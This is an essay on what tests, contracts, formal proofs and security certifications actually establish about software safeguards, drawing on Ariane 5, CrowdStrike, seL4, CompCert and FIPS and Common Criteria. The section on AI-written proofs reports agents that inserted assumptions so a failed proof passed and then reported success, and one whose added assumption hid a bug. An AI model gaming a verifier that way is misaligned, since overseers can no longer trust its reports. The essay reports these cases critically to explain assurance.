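Ariane 5's backup inertial reference system had the same hardware and software as the main one, and it shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The Inquiry Board traced this to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware faults. A backup is a sensible precaution against such faults, but it does not protect against a design error that both units share.

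Engineers hoped that programs written by separate teams and combined by voting, like the three described earlier, would not share errors. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification without discussing it with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

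The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but this happened on 1,255, and on two of those eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and in a preliminary analysis all the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but can go wrong with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification.

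Some supporters of the voting method attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The study covered a single application, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may help less than it would if failures were independent, not that it never helps.

Recent experiments with AI-written programs support both halves of that conclusion. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the 200-case test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together on 429, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, although independent failures would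 have brought it below one. Of all possible groups of three, 68% never failed. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Votes among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all five.

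These results are about programs that do the same job, so the figures do not apply directly to safeguards. But the results still give a company good reason to doubt that two classifiers built on the same language model will fail independently.

### What a company can claim, and on what evidence

A company can still make useful claims about a safeguard at this stage if each claim stays within the evidence. The programmers' tests of the permission check with made-up calls support the claim that, for the kinds of call they tried, this version refuses tools the user has not allowed. Such unit tests are more convincing if they include specific values in every field, which CrowdStrike now requires for every type of pattern.

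An integration test connects the check to the real code that calls it and the real database of permissions. It can show that the components match in the number, order and meaning of the values they exchange. A test with a simulated caller or database is weaker evidence, because the people who write the simulation build in their own understanding of the interface, which may be wrong.

To claim that the check is connected, the company needs a record from the running service showing that it is. The company could use the email and file systems' own logs to match each email sent and file changed with a decision by the check. A single action without a matching decision would disprove the claim that the check covers every route. A status page that reads "ready" is weak evidence unless that status depends on work the component has recently completed.

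To check that the service obeys a refusal, which matching the records does not show, testers can send a known-bad input, one that the system should certainly stop, through the live path. For example, they might use a test account that has not allowed the email tool, ask the assistant to email a mailbox the company owns, and check whether the message arrived. Giving the fifty-day verifier a deliberately faulty record on its first day would probably have revealed the problem at once. Repeating the test regularly would also reveal a component that later becomes disconnected.

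Fault injection means breaking something on purpose to see how the rest of the system responds. Testers could make the permissions database unreachable, or delay the check's answers, and see whether the assistant goes ahead without permission. Oswal and Cadeddu designed their system to refuse every action when the authorising component is unreachable, and they accept that an outage there will stop every agent that depends on it. A design like this needs a test because the code that handles a failure may never have run. Srivastava also recommends tests under heavy load and with the monitoring system failing. To support a claim that two safeguards fail independently, Srivastava wants a test with both degraded at once.

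In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small group of users, watches for trouble, and then either extends the release or reverses it. Before the July fault, CrowdStrike staged new versions of its sensor but not the pattern files, and it has since begun staging those too. Releasing to a small group first would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because the affected machines crashed. Staged release is much less informative about quiet failures. A dangerous request that slips past a classifier may produce no complaint, and even if someone checks 300 uses and finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1%.

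With all these kinds of evidence, the company might claim, "Version 1.4 of the permission check is connected to the email and file tools. In May 2026, all 12,000 actions by these tools had a matching decision. None of the 40 test requests made without permission led to an action, nor did any request made while the check was switched off." This would be far more informative than "the permission check has been validated", but it would not show that the assistant never acts without permission. The claim covers only two tools, and 40 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%.

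### Component contracts

At CrowdStrike and Boeing and in the Ariane programme, one part of the system depended on an assumption about another part, and nobody had properly checked that assumption. A component contract records such assumptions. It states what the component guarantees and what conditions its surroundings must meet for the guarantee to hold.

Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, use the example of a fuel gauge for heavy vehicles. One software component guarantees to turn a sensor reading into a fuel level using the formula

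level = 100 × (reading − *empty*) / (*full* − *empty*),

rounded down and kept between 0 and 100. Here *empty* and *full* are the readings for an empty and a full tank. Suppose they are 200 and 1,000, so that a reading of 600 means the tank is half full. If engineers reuse the component in a lorry whose empty tank gives a reading of 300, but forget to change the setting, the gauge will show 12% when there is no fuel left. The driver may then lose engine power, which can make a heavy vehicle hard to control. Yet the component has calculated exactly what its contract guarantees.

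Graydon and Bate conclude that engineers have to judge a component's safety in the system where they will use it. A contract listing the component's assumptions helps, but meeting them all is not enough. The list is never certain to be complete, because people can't reliably name everything their software depends on and a formal model may oversimplify the world. Some evidence carries over to a new system, such as an inspection showing that the test plan covers all the requirements. But the tests need repeating if engineers compile the program for a different processor, and measurements of its running time seldom carry over.

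Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, a part that a supplier develops without knowing which vehicle will use it is called a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes a context, including the safety requirements and the design of the surrounding system, and develops the part to the standard on that basis. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues explain in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* that whoever integrates the part into a real system must then establish that the assumptions hold there. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a chip maker's safety document, likewise requires the integrator to verify and fulfil every assumption about how the chip will be used. According to Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software*, adapting a software element to a particular system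 produces a new set of tests.

The supplier can claim that the part meets its requirements in the assumed context, but only the integrator can make a claim about a particular car. Šljivo and colleagues note that the standard specifies what information the two sides need but gives no guidance on how to record and check the assumptions systematically.

Writing down an assumption is useful only if someone compares it with reality. CrowdStrike's definition listed 21 fields, but nobody compared it with the code, which supplied 20. The company now makes that comparison automatically whenever it builds the sensor. A contract for the permission check might assume that every tool call passes through the check, that each call carries the real user's identity, and that the service obeys a refusal. All three assumptions concern the rest of the service, so testing the check alone cannot confirm them.

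### When a full test is too costly or too dangerous

Engineers often have good reasons not to test a complete system. Simulating one Starliner flight from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours. No test bench can reproduce a rocket's acceleration in all directions, and testing a halt switch on a live service would interrupt customers' work.

The Ariane engineers originally planned to include the real inertial units in their flight simulations, but dropped the idea in 1992. They argued that the units were already fully qualified, that the laboratory could not produce precise enough signals for them, that only a model could simulate the units' failures, and that the units ran on a faster cycle than the simulator. The Inquiry Board considered these arguments technically valid but still thought the decision was a mistake. A system test is meant to show whether the parts work together for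 the particular mission, and for that a less accurate test with the real unit was better than a more accurate one without it. The engineers could have exercised all of the unit's software and most of its electronics by feeding it artificial signals. The Board allowed simulators to replace real parts where necessary, but only after carefully checking that earlier tests had fully covered those parts.

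The number of runs needed also depends on what the test is for. Demonstrating a very low failure rate can take thousands or millions of runs, whereas one run may be enough to find a broken connection. One simulation with the right trajectory would have exposed Ariane 5's fault, and one test pattern with a specific value in the 21st field would have exposed CrowdStrike's. The right test is easy to name afterwards, as Mulholland pointed out about Starliner, and the engineers had many other conditions to worry about. But running the real equipment once through its normal mission is a natural test to choose beforehand, and it would have been enough for both Starliner and Ariane 5.

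Boeing has since promised to simulate the flight from launch to docking in one run and from undocking to landing in another, and to specify which hardware must be in the laboratory for each test. These two runs still don't test the whole mission at once, but they remove the breaks where the known errors went unnoticed. NASA's review of the flight led to 61 corrective actions, including using emulators similar enough to the real system to reveal such problems.

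When an end-to-end test would be dangerous, testers can often reduce the possible harm and still test most of the real path. They can point the assistant's tools at dummy mailboxes and files, or try the halt switch on a few internal accounts before using it more widely. If part of the path remains untested, the claim should name that part. For example, a company could write, "The halt switch stopped all 50 tasks on our internal accounts within two seconds, but we have never used it on customers' accounts." A customer can then see what the company knows and which test to ask for next.

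## What can be claimed for a component on the strength of its design or a proof?

The externally checkable log in the example has no code, so nobody can test it or connect it to anything. The company may still have good evidence that the design is coherent, or that a log built to it would work if certain assumptions hold. Claiming that the finished log follows the design would require separate evidence about the code.

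Suppose each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, and every hour the company sends the newest hash to several outside organisations. A hash is a short fingerprint computed so that nobody can feasibly find a different entry with the same one. Anyone who alters an old entry must change every later entry to keep the chain consistent, and the newest hash will no longer match the outside organisations' copies.

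### What evidence about a design supports

In a design review, people who did not write the design look for gaps and contradictions. A reviewer might notice that the document doesn't specify what the outsiders should do if an hourly hash fails to arrive. The reviewers in *AI with Authority*, discussed below, also examine what a plan deliberately leaves out.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to write proofs about an operating system. One agent spent about two days revising its own design for a difficult part, and every revision had new problems. Another agent then read the design documents and quickly found deep flaws, and another reviewer found more. About ten rounds of review took place within a few hours, and each found new problems. The agents also had to write the central definitions and statements in a language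 that a proof checker can read, which makes vagueness harder to hide. The original agent then finished the work in about two hours. A clean review still shows only that these reviewers found no more flaws.

In threat modelling, analysts identify who might want to defeat a component, what those people could do, and which part of the design would stop them. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) lists nine threats to a system for checking software, with a mechanism against each. For the log, threat modelling would soon reveal that an insider could keep an event from being recorded or send different hashes to different outsiders. The chain of hashes prevents neither. A threat model helps find such holes, but it leaves out the threats that nobody thought of.

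A simulation runs a model of the design on selected cases. In model checking, a program explores every state the model can reach and reports any that breaks a stated rule. This is good at finding faults that depend on a rare order of events, but the number of states grows very fast as parts are added. Ten parts with ten states each have ten billion combinations, so engineers simplify the model, which may then differ from the code. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) describes a compromise in which engineers model the changed parts of a system in detail and the rest coarsely. This approach uncovered six severe bugs, and the system's developers adopted the fixes. If it had found no bugs, that result would have applied to the model and not necessarily to the code.

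Precedent is weaker evidence. If other organisations have run similar logs for years, the design probably contains no elementary mistake, but the Ariane 5 accident shows that a good record may count for little under new conditions.

The strongest evidence about a design is a proof, like the one imagined earlier for the log. That proof would assume that nobody can forge a hash and that the outsider kept an honest copy. Once the log is built, an assessor who is 95% sure that the code follows the design and 90% sure that these assumptions hold can be at least 85% sure that the log detects changes, because the chance that at least one of those beliefs is wrong is at most 15%.

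The code is often the larger source of doubt. The core of Raft, a widely used protocol for keeping copies of data consistent across several computers, has a formal specification. In *finding bugs in raft implementations*, Antithesis reports faults in programs that implement Raft. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also grants that programmers who started without the specification would have produced many more bugs.

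### Why an unbuilt component earns no credit today

All of this evidence supports only conditional statements about the log. The company could say, "If we build the log as designed, and at least one outsider keeps the hourly hashes, that outsider will be able to detect any change to an entry made before the last hash." Even if this is true, it supports no claim about the service customers are using, because the first condition is false today.

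Hickey (2026) handles this well in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, which proposes replacing large compilers, which turn source code into machine code, with a small proven translator so that people have less unproven software to trust. Hickey states that this benefit depends on a proof-checking component that does not exist yet, and includes a table separating what Hickey and others have built from what the paper only proposes. The paper also has a scorecard for an imaginary message router, on which every check is marked "PASS" and the proof has caught ten out of ten planted bugs. Hickey labels these figures as illustrative. Without that label, readers would naturally take them for test results.

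In an estimate of present risk, the credit for an unbuilt component should be zero. Suppose, as before, that about 50 dangerous requests a year get past the classifier unflagged. The company has designed another classifier that should catch half of those. The present rate is still 50 a year, not 25. The company may make a forecast, as long as it calls it one. If there is an 80% chance that the new classifier will be running for the last three months of the year, and if it works as hoped, the expected number for the year is

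50 − 0.8 × ¼ × 25 = 45.

This forecast depends on a delivery date and on an untested catch rate, and the company should state both.

### What a formal proof connects

A formal proof is a mathematical argument precise enough for a program, called a proof checker, to check every step. It can be about code as well as designs. In *Theorem Proving and Algebra*, Goguen (2006) stresses the computer scientist Avra Cohn's point that verification relates two models, one of the system and one of what its designers want. Either model may be a poor description even if the two agree perfectly. Goguen also quotes Cohn's warning that the word "verified" must not "confer a false sense of security".

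The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. One of its jobs is to keep programs on the same computer from interfering with each other. In 2009 the developers proved that the kernel's C source code does what its specification says. The seL4 project has since extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The project has also proved security properties of the specification, which matters because a kernel could follow a bad specification exactly and still be insecure.

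The seL4 proof does not extend to the hardware. According to *What the Proofs Assume*, it assumes that the processor works as documented, has not been tampered with, and stays within its operating conditions. It also assumes that the startup code and the hand-written assembly code, which manages some of the processor's memory functions, are correct.

The proof also covers only certain configurations. In *Which code is verified?*, an answer on the project's forum, a developer explains that under a given set of options, every function in the kernel's C code has a proof, has an explicit assumption about it, or is never called. With the options discussed there, the proof did not cover any of the code for 32-bit Intel processors. The project later added proofs for two more architectures. A product can therefore truthfully advertise that it runs seL4 even if some or all of the proofs do not apply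 to the version it uses.

Individual theorems have their own limits. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where the kernel originated, presented a proof that seL4 controls how information flows between programs. The proof applied to 8,830 lines of C code, but it did not cover timing channels, which leak information through how long an operation takes. It also required engineers to switch off direct memory access, which lets devices such as disks read and write memory without going through the processor. The theorem does not apply to a system that runs seL4 with direct memory access switched on.

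### What proofs have left out

In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which coordinate work or data across several computers. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, posted the study's abstract to a mailing list for safety engineers. The abstract mentions crashed servers, wrong results and bugs that undermined the verification itself. Faria (2017), replying in the same thread, thought the abstract alone might mislead and added a passage that located the bugs in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the "shim layer", the unproven code that connects a verified program to the operating system and the network. The team spent more than eight months looking for errors in the proven protocols and found none.

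The auxiliary tools include scripts that run the verifier and print its result, so a bug in these scripts can make a failed proof look like a success. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the study, points out that a specification may also guarantee too little or too much. For example, IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that the system carries out each request exactly once, so a system could satisfy it and still make the same payment twice.

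CompCert, a compiler with a proof that the machine instructions it produces behave as the source program says, shows a similar pattern. The proof's guarantee depends on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, including parts that nobody has proved. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews the known bugs in CompCert and two variants. None were in the proven parts. Most were in the last, unproven step, which expands the compiler's internal instructions and prints them as text. One variant printed "and" where it should have printed "nand", which gives the opposite result. The mistake survived because programs rarely use that instruction, and the developers found it by compiling randomly generated programs.

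Some of CompCert's specifications were wrong too. They failed to list all the registers (the processor's small internal storage locations) that certain instructions overwrite. This apparently did no harm, since the compiler kept nothing important in those registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that used them, and the compiler would then have produced incorrect code even though every proof still went through. Monniaux and Boulmé recommend ordinary remedies such as systematically testing the printing code. They note that academic researchers have given more attention to other unproven parts, where nobody had found any bugs affecting the compiled code.

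Specification errors can survive for years. Engineers at Amazon Web Services had written 169 small proofs about a library of C code that many of their security products rely on. Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Verified Code*, spent a year repeating this work with other tools. They found no new bugs in the library but several in the specifications. In one proof, the program was supposed to check a property only if a number *a* satisfied both

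*a* < *b* − 5 and *a* ≥ *b* + 5.

No number satisfies both, so the check could never run and therefore could never fail. Another proof used a simplified stand-in for a function that deletes an entry from a table. The stand-in did not reduce the count of entries, which concealed an error in a different specification. Amazon responded to the team's first report with a large review that found many similar problems.

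Sometimes the model behind a proof omits something that matters. In 2017 researchers found a weakness in WPA2, the protocol protecting most Wi-Fi networks, although others had proved years earlier that its key exchange kept the key secret. The proof was still correct, but its model did not cover when a device should start using the key, which is where the weakness was.

### How strong a proof can be

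Proofs are still strong evidence despite these cases. Hostile and patient experts searched the proven parts of several complex systems and found essentially nothing, and Monniaux and Boulmé put the number of bugs found in CompCert many orders of magnitude below that of ordinary compilers. Proof checkers can also have bugs, and the one used for CompCert has had about one critical bug a year. But Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that someone would accidentally run into such a bug and prove a false theorem without noticing anything odd.

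Within its boundary, a proof also covers far more than testing can. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. A proof covers every one, including the single input that an attacker might look for. This largely removes the difficulty that test inputs may not resemble those in use, for the properties and the attackers that the model includes. For a small, well-defined component such as the permission check, a proof with a clearly stated boundary can therefore be stronger evidence than any feasible test. (The highest levels of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, also call for formal methods.)

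A stated boundary also tells testers where to look. Someone with a month to test CompCert should spend it on the printing code. Without a stated boundary, a reader who hears that a system is "formally verified" may expect the proof to cover the whole product, when it may cover only one property of one module.

### When AI writes the proofs

Until recently, proofs of this kind were too laborious for most software. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that in 102 days, their AI agents wrote most of a proof about xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code. The agents wrote nearly 1.3 million of the proof's roughly 1.6 million lines, and other tools generated the rest. Under the theorem, for instance, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the machine can print only that or one of a few listed error messages.

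The work uncovered 13 bugs, including ten in the kernel. Testing had missed one of these because developers had run xv6 only on an emulator whose default settings differ from the official hardware specification. The kernel would not have handled certain memory events on hardware that follows the specification. Another bug was in the hardware model that the proof relied on. Under that model, one processor core could accidentally restore access to memory just after another core had withdrawn that access. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed because they could not complete part of their proof, and the model's developers agreed that it was a bug.

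A proof checker checks the 1.6 million lines of proof, so nobody has to read them. But someone has to understand the theorem, whose statement depends on 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions and about 21,000 lines of the hardware model. The theorem limits what the machine may print but doesn't guarantee that it will print anything, so a machine that never printed would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to confirm that it does respond. They have not proved that one program cannot spy on another.

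They almost missed a much worse gap. Near the end of the project, they asked an agent to file away the documents for the finished parts, expecting everything to be finished, and the agent replied that one part was not. The theorem that the file system survives a crash was empty, because it assumed that the computer started with a fresh copy of the disk after every crash. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read in full. The proof checker reported no error because the theorem was true.

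*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote a collection of security software and met 49,280 proof obligations, the individual statements that a verifier must establish. In a single comparison, about six hours of supervision replaced about six weeks of a junior developer's work on one encryption component. For most of the collection, the agents proved only that the programs avoid errors such as reading outside an array, not that they compute the right result.

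One of these programs handled SSH, a protocol for secure connections between computers. The agent had swapped two fields in the formula for deriving encryption keys, and nobody had stated the correct formula as a property to prove. When the program connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed. Another program encoded messages correctly only for the smallest of several security settings, and published test values for the larger settings revealed the mistake. Ordinary tests caught these errors even though all the proofs had succeeded, because the test values and OpenSSH came from people who did not share the agent's misunderstanding.

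Agents may also weaken what they are asked to prove by adding assumptions. When one of Philipp's agents could not complete a proof, it inserted instructions for the verifier to assume the missing facts, then reported success. A human reviewer caught this. One of Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents added an assumption that hid a bug the agent had not noticed.

In "Zero-Trust Formal Methods", Philipp tries to reduce what people must take on trust. Every result comes with a trust manifest, a list of the assumptions, unproven programs and other parts it still depends on. A tool compares the manifest with shortcuts in the code, such as assumed facts, and the check fails if they differ. Independent checkers also confirm the answers of the solvers, the large programs that do most of the logical reasoning in automated verification. This seems sensible, as Philipp found faults in five solvers. The manifest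 is still fairly long, and includes compilers, programs that read input files, and the specifications.

Philipp concludes that the specifications matter most and that no tool can check whether they are adequate. Outside reviewers examined one important specification six times and rejected it four times before accepting it, while the agents' own validator reported complete success in every round. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) likewise calls a proof "only as good as the statement it proves". It adds that a specification written after the code merely describes what the code does, presumably including its mistakes.

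Some checks can at least expose bad specifications. Hickey wants every specification to come with a concrete example that meets its conditions, which would have exposed Amazon's impossible pair of inequalities. Engineers can also plant bugs in the code and see whether the proof fails. Philipp tried this with 492 altered programs, and the verifier rejected 396. Many of the remaining changes were harmless, but one altered checker would have printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. Philipp's proofs did not then cover the code that printed the verdict, but he has since extended them to cover much of it.

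These checks cannot determine what the specification should require. An agent will probably soon be able to prove that the permission check never allows a tool missing from the user's list. But someone would still have to decide whether a user who once allowed the assistant to send email meant to let it email strangers.

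## What do security certificates and audits count as validated?

Most customers see only a certificate or an auditor's report, never the supplier's test records or proofs, and trust that the issuer examined the right things. Issuers examine very different things. NIST certifies components that encrypt data, Common Criteria bodies certify products, US government assessors examine whole information systems, and SOC 2 auditors report on how a company runs its safeguards.

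### An algorithm, a module and a product

Suppose the company with the AI assistant advertises that it protects customers' files with "FIPS-validated encryption". FIPS 140-3 is the US federal standard for cryptographic modules. It replaced FIPS 140-2, whose certificates became historical in September 2026. The advertisement could refer to an algorithm, a module or the whole service, but NIST's certificates cover only algorithms and modules, though a simple product such as a smart card can itself be a module.

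An algorithm certificate covers the least. Under the procedure described in NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program*, a laboratory tells NIST's test server what the implementation can do, such as which message lengths it accepts. The server then generates suitable inputs and checks the implementation's outputs. NIST never receives the implementation itself. Passing is good evidence that the implementation computes the algorithm correctly, but it could still save its secret keys in a file that anyone can read.

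A module certificate covers the component that contains the algorithm, including how it creates, stores and erases keys, who may operate it, and how it tests itself. *Test Evidence Workstream*, NIST's account of a project to automate the programme, sorts the laboratories' evidence by whether it comes from reading the vendor's documents, inspecting the source code, or running the module. For some documents, such as user guides, NIST needs only the laboratory's assurance that it checked them.

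Each certificate names the version that the laboratory tested and, where relevant, the operating environment. Under some certificates, NIST regards the module as validated only if the user installs and configures it as its published security policy specifies. NIST's *Validated Modules* adds that the standard has no requirements about a module's supply chain, so nobody assesses the suppliers' reliability or ownership.

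A product that contains a validated module may use it for only some of its encryption. The assistant's programmers might encrypt stored files with the validated module and backup copies with another library. NIST therefore advises federal buyers to ask for a signed letter that gives the certificate number and confirms that the module provides all the cryptography in the product. Even if the letter is truthful, the product may still fail to send the right data to the module.

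Vendors also advertise modules that are still waiting for a certificate. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes two public lists of such modules. A laboratory is still testing the modules on the "implementation under test" list. For those on the "modules in process" list, the laboratory has finished testing and signed a recommendation that NIST validate them. NIST's reviewers then read the submission, send comments, and sometimes ask for more testing. Both listings are voluntary, and NIST warns that neither guarantees a certificate. French and Cawthra announced in conference slides that from July 2017 NIST would drop any module from the "implementation under test" list after 18 months, so some modules had evidently stayed there for a long time.

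### Does unvalidated encryption protect nothing?

If a US federal agency encrypts data with a module that has no validation certificate, NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats the data as "unprotected plaintext". An agency that requires encryption must therefore use a validated module.

There is a good case for such a strict rule. Faulty encryption usually looks like sound encryption. In 2006 a programming change in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, reduced the keys it generated to a tiny set of possibilities, and nobody reported the flaw for about 20 months. An agency that buys hundreds of products can't examine the encryption in each, and a fixed rule spares its officials from arguing with every vendor that considers its module good enough. The rule is also consistent with the National Research Council committee's refusal to regard a system of unknown dependability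 as dependable.

The rule is wrong, however, as an estimate of risk. A thief who steals a laptop encrypted with a sound but unvalidated module will almost certainly learn nothing from it. The rule also treats a module that a laboratory has tested and recommended the same as one that nobody has tested. A certificate does not guarantee sound encryption either. In 2017 Matúš Nemec and colleagues reported that a software library in widely used security chips generated weak keys, although products containing it had FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria certificates.

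The rule can make data less safe. A certificate covers a particular version, so when a vendor fixes a security hole, the fixed version has no certificate. FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, distinguishes an "update stream", which contains the latest fixes, from a stream that contains only validated versions. It acknowledges that a provider sometimes cannot meet the requirements for both validation and prompt repair.

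Slow validation makes this conflict worse. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2020), an earlier version of the programme's page, warned of "a significant backlog", and the same warning remained when NIST began offering interim certificates to modules submitted before 2024. On 21 September 2026, sec-certs' *Modules In Process*, which records NIST's list every day, counted 202 modules. NIST's *Modules In Process List* notes that the next step may be up to the laboratory or the vendor, so NIST is not always responsible for the delay.

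Both NIST and FedRAMP have softened the rule's effects. NIST's *Announcements Archive* records that in March 2018 NIST added a separate route for revalidating modules after fixes for publicly listed vulnerabilities. The interim certificates last two years instead of five, and NIST grants them after checking that the submission is complete, without the usual full review. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) goes further and accepts the update stream of a validated module, except for any new algorithms in it. Depending on the level of certification, providers may, should or must use such modules.

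These exceptions seem right. The strict rule is useful for deciding what an agency may buy, but it is a poor guide to whether an administrator should install an urgent fix.

### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A laboratory evaluates the product, and a national body issues the certificate. The developer first writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it should resist, the assumptions about its surroundings, its security functions, and how thoroughly the evaluators should check them. The evaluators check that the security target is consistent and then compare the product with it.

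The developer can largely choose which claims to make, unless customers insist on a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product. The certificate applies to the evaluated configuration, a particular version with particular parts and settings. If the security target assumes that remote administration is off, a customer who switches it on is using a configuration that nobody evaluated.

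Common Criteria evaluators may rely on NIST to validate a product's encryption. According to Apted's conference slides on the US scheme's policy, a product's cryptography needs NIST validation wherever NIST offers it, but either an algorithm certificate or a module certificate is enough. A Common Criteria certificate may therefore depend on NIST's black-box test of an algorithm, and the buyer has to check the security target to see whether it does.

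The standard defines seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Each level requires more evidence from the developer or more work from the evaluators than the one before. From EAL4 upwards, the evaluators also assume increasingly capable attackers when they look for weaknesses.

| Level | Official name | Main additions | Attacker assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Evaluators test the product against a description of its functions | Basic |
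| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Developer supplies a basic design and its own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | More thorough tests, and checks on security where the product is developed | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Detailed design, and access to source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Design in a structured notation | Moderate |
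| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Formal model of the security policy, and more complete design evidence | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal design, and evaluators repeat all the developer's tests | High |

A higher Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) means that evaluators examined a product's claimed security functions more closely, not that the product has more of them. Suppose one firewall has an EAL2 certificate for ten functions, including encrypted administration and protection of its logs, and another has an EAL5 certificate only for keeping two networks apart. Evaluators examined the second firewall more closely but for a much narrower claim, so its certificate gives a customer no evidence about whether it protects its logs.

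Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002, based on a protection profile that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual or accidental attempts to breach security. The certificate was accurate, but it was not evidence that the system could withstand determined attackers on the internet. Two products can be compared by assurance level only if their claims and assumptions are about the same. The US scheme has largely replaced the levels with protection profiles that specify both the claims and the tests, which makes it harder for developers to pick easy claims.

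Certifying two products separately does not certify their combination. Common Criteria has separate rules for composed products, in which one evaluated component depends on another. The developer writes a new security target for the combination, and evaluators check whether the base component provides what the dependent one relies on. They then test the two together and look for weaknesses that the combination introduces. Composed products can be evaluated at three assurance levels, CAP-A to CAP-C. Even CAP-C covers only attackers of enhanced-basic ability, as at EAL4, because evaluators may know too little about the base component's internals to justify a stronger claim.

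Smart cards usually follow a different procedure. The chip's evaluators pass a detailed report to the software's evaluators, who then examine the complete card. This allows much higher assurance levels, but the chip maker must share information. Either set of rules would have helped with the reused inertial unit on Ariane 5.

### Control statuses and assessments in US government systems

Federal agencies choose safeguards for their information systems from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, and record the status of each. The catalogue ranges from account management and encryption to staff training. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) lists the five statuses that cloud providers on its older certification route must use:

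- *Implemented* means that the control is in place.
- *Partially implemented* means that some of it is in place.
- *Planned* means that the provider intends to put it in place.
- *Alternative implementation* means that the provider meets the aim in some other way.
- *Not applicable* means that the control has no role in this system.

These statuses record only whether a control exists. The provider and an independent assessor must each report separately on how well it works. A reader who sees only "implemented" beside 300 controls does not know the results of any test.

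"Partially implemented" is the least informative. It could describe a permission check that covers 19 of 20 tools, which would probably stop most unauthorised actions, or the assistant's unconnected halt switch, which would stop none.

SP 800-53A, NIST's companion guide for assessors, describes how to check whether controls work. Assessors can *examine* something (read, inspect or observe it), *interview* the people involved, or *test* a mechanism or activity by running it and comparing the actual result with the expected one. For the halt switch, an assessor could read the code, ask the engineer on night duty how to use it, or press it and check what happens.

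Each method's depth and coverage can each be basic, focused or comprehensive. Depth is how closely the assessor looks. In a basic test, the assessor treats the mechanism as a black box, while a comprehensive test requires detailed knowledge of how it works inside. Coverage is how many items the assessor looks at, and which ones. Studying every line of the halt switch's code on one of 40 servers gives great depth but little coverage. Pressing the switch on all 40 without looking inside gives great coverage but little depth.

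The assessor reports each requirement as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The guide suggests methods for assessing each control, but the organisation chooses which to use, so a finding of "satisfied" may be based entirely on documents and interviews. Readers need to know the assessment's method, depth and coverage to interpret the finding.

### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP has been trying to replace much of this paperwork with measurements. Under its older route, Rev5, each control came with a particular interview, test or examination, according to Schellman, which carries out such assessments. The new route, FedRAMP 20x, uses broader statements of what a provider should achieve, called Key Security Indicators. One requires the provider to keep reviewing whether its computers limit incoming and outgoing network traffic.

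After two pilots, FedRAMP published a single set of rules for both its Rev5 and 20x routes in June 2026. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that 20x would open to general applications in August. The new rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027. Both routes use certification classes, which FedRAMP (2026) defines as categories of assurance, from minimal at Class A to significant at Class D.

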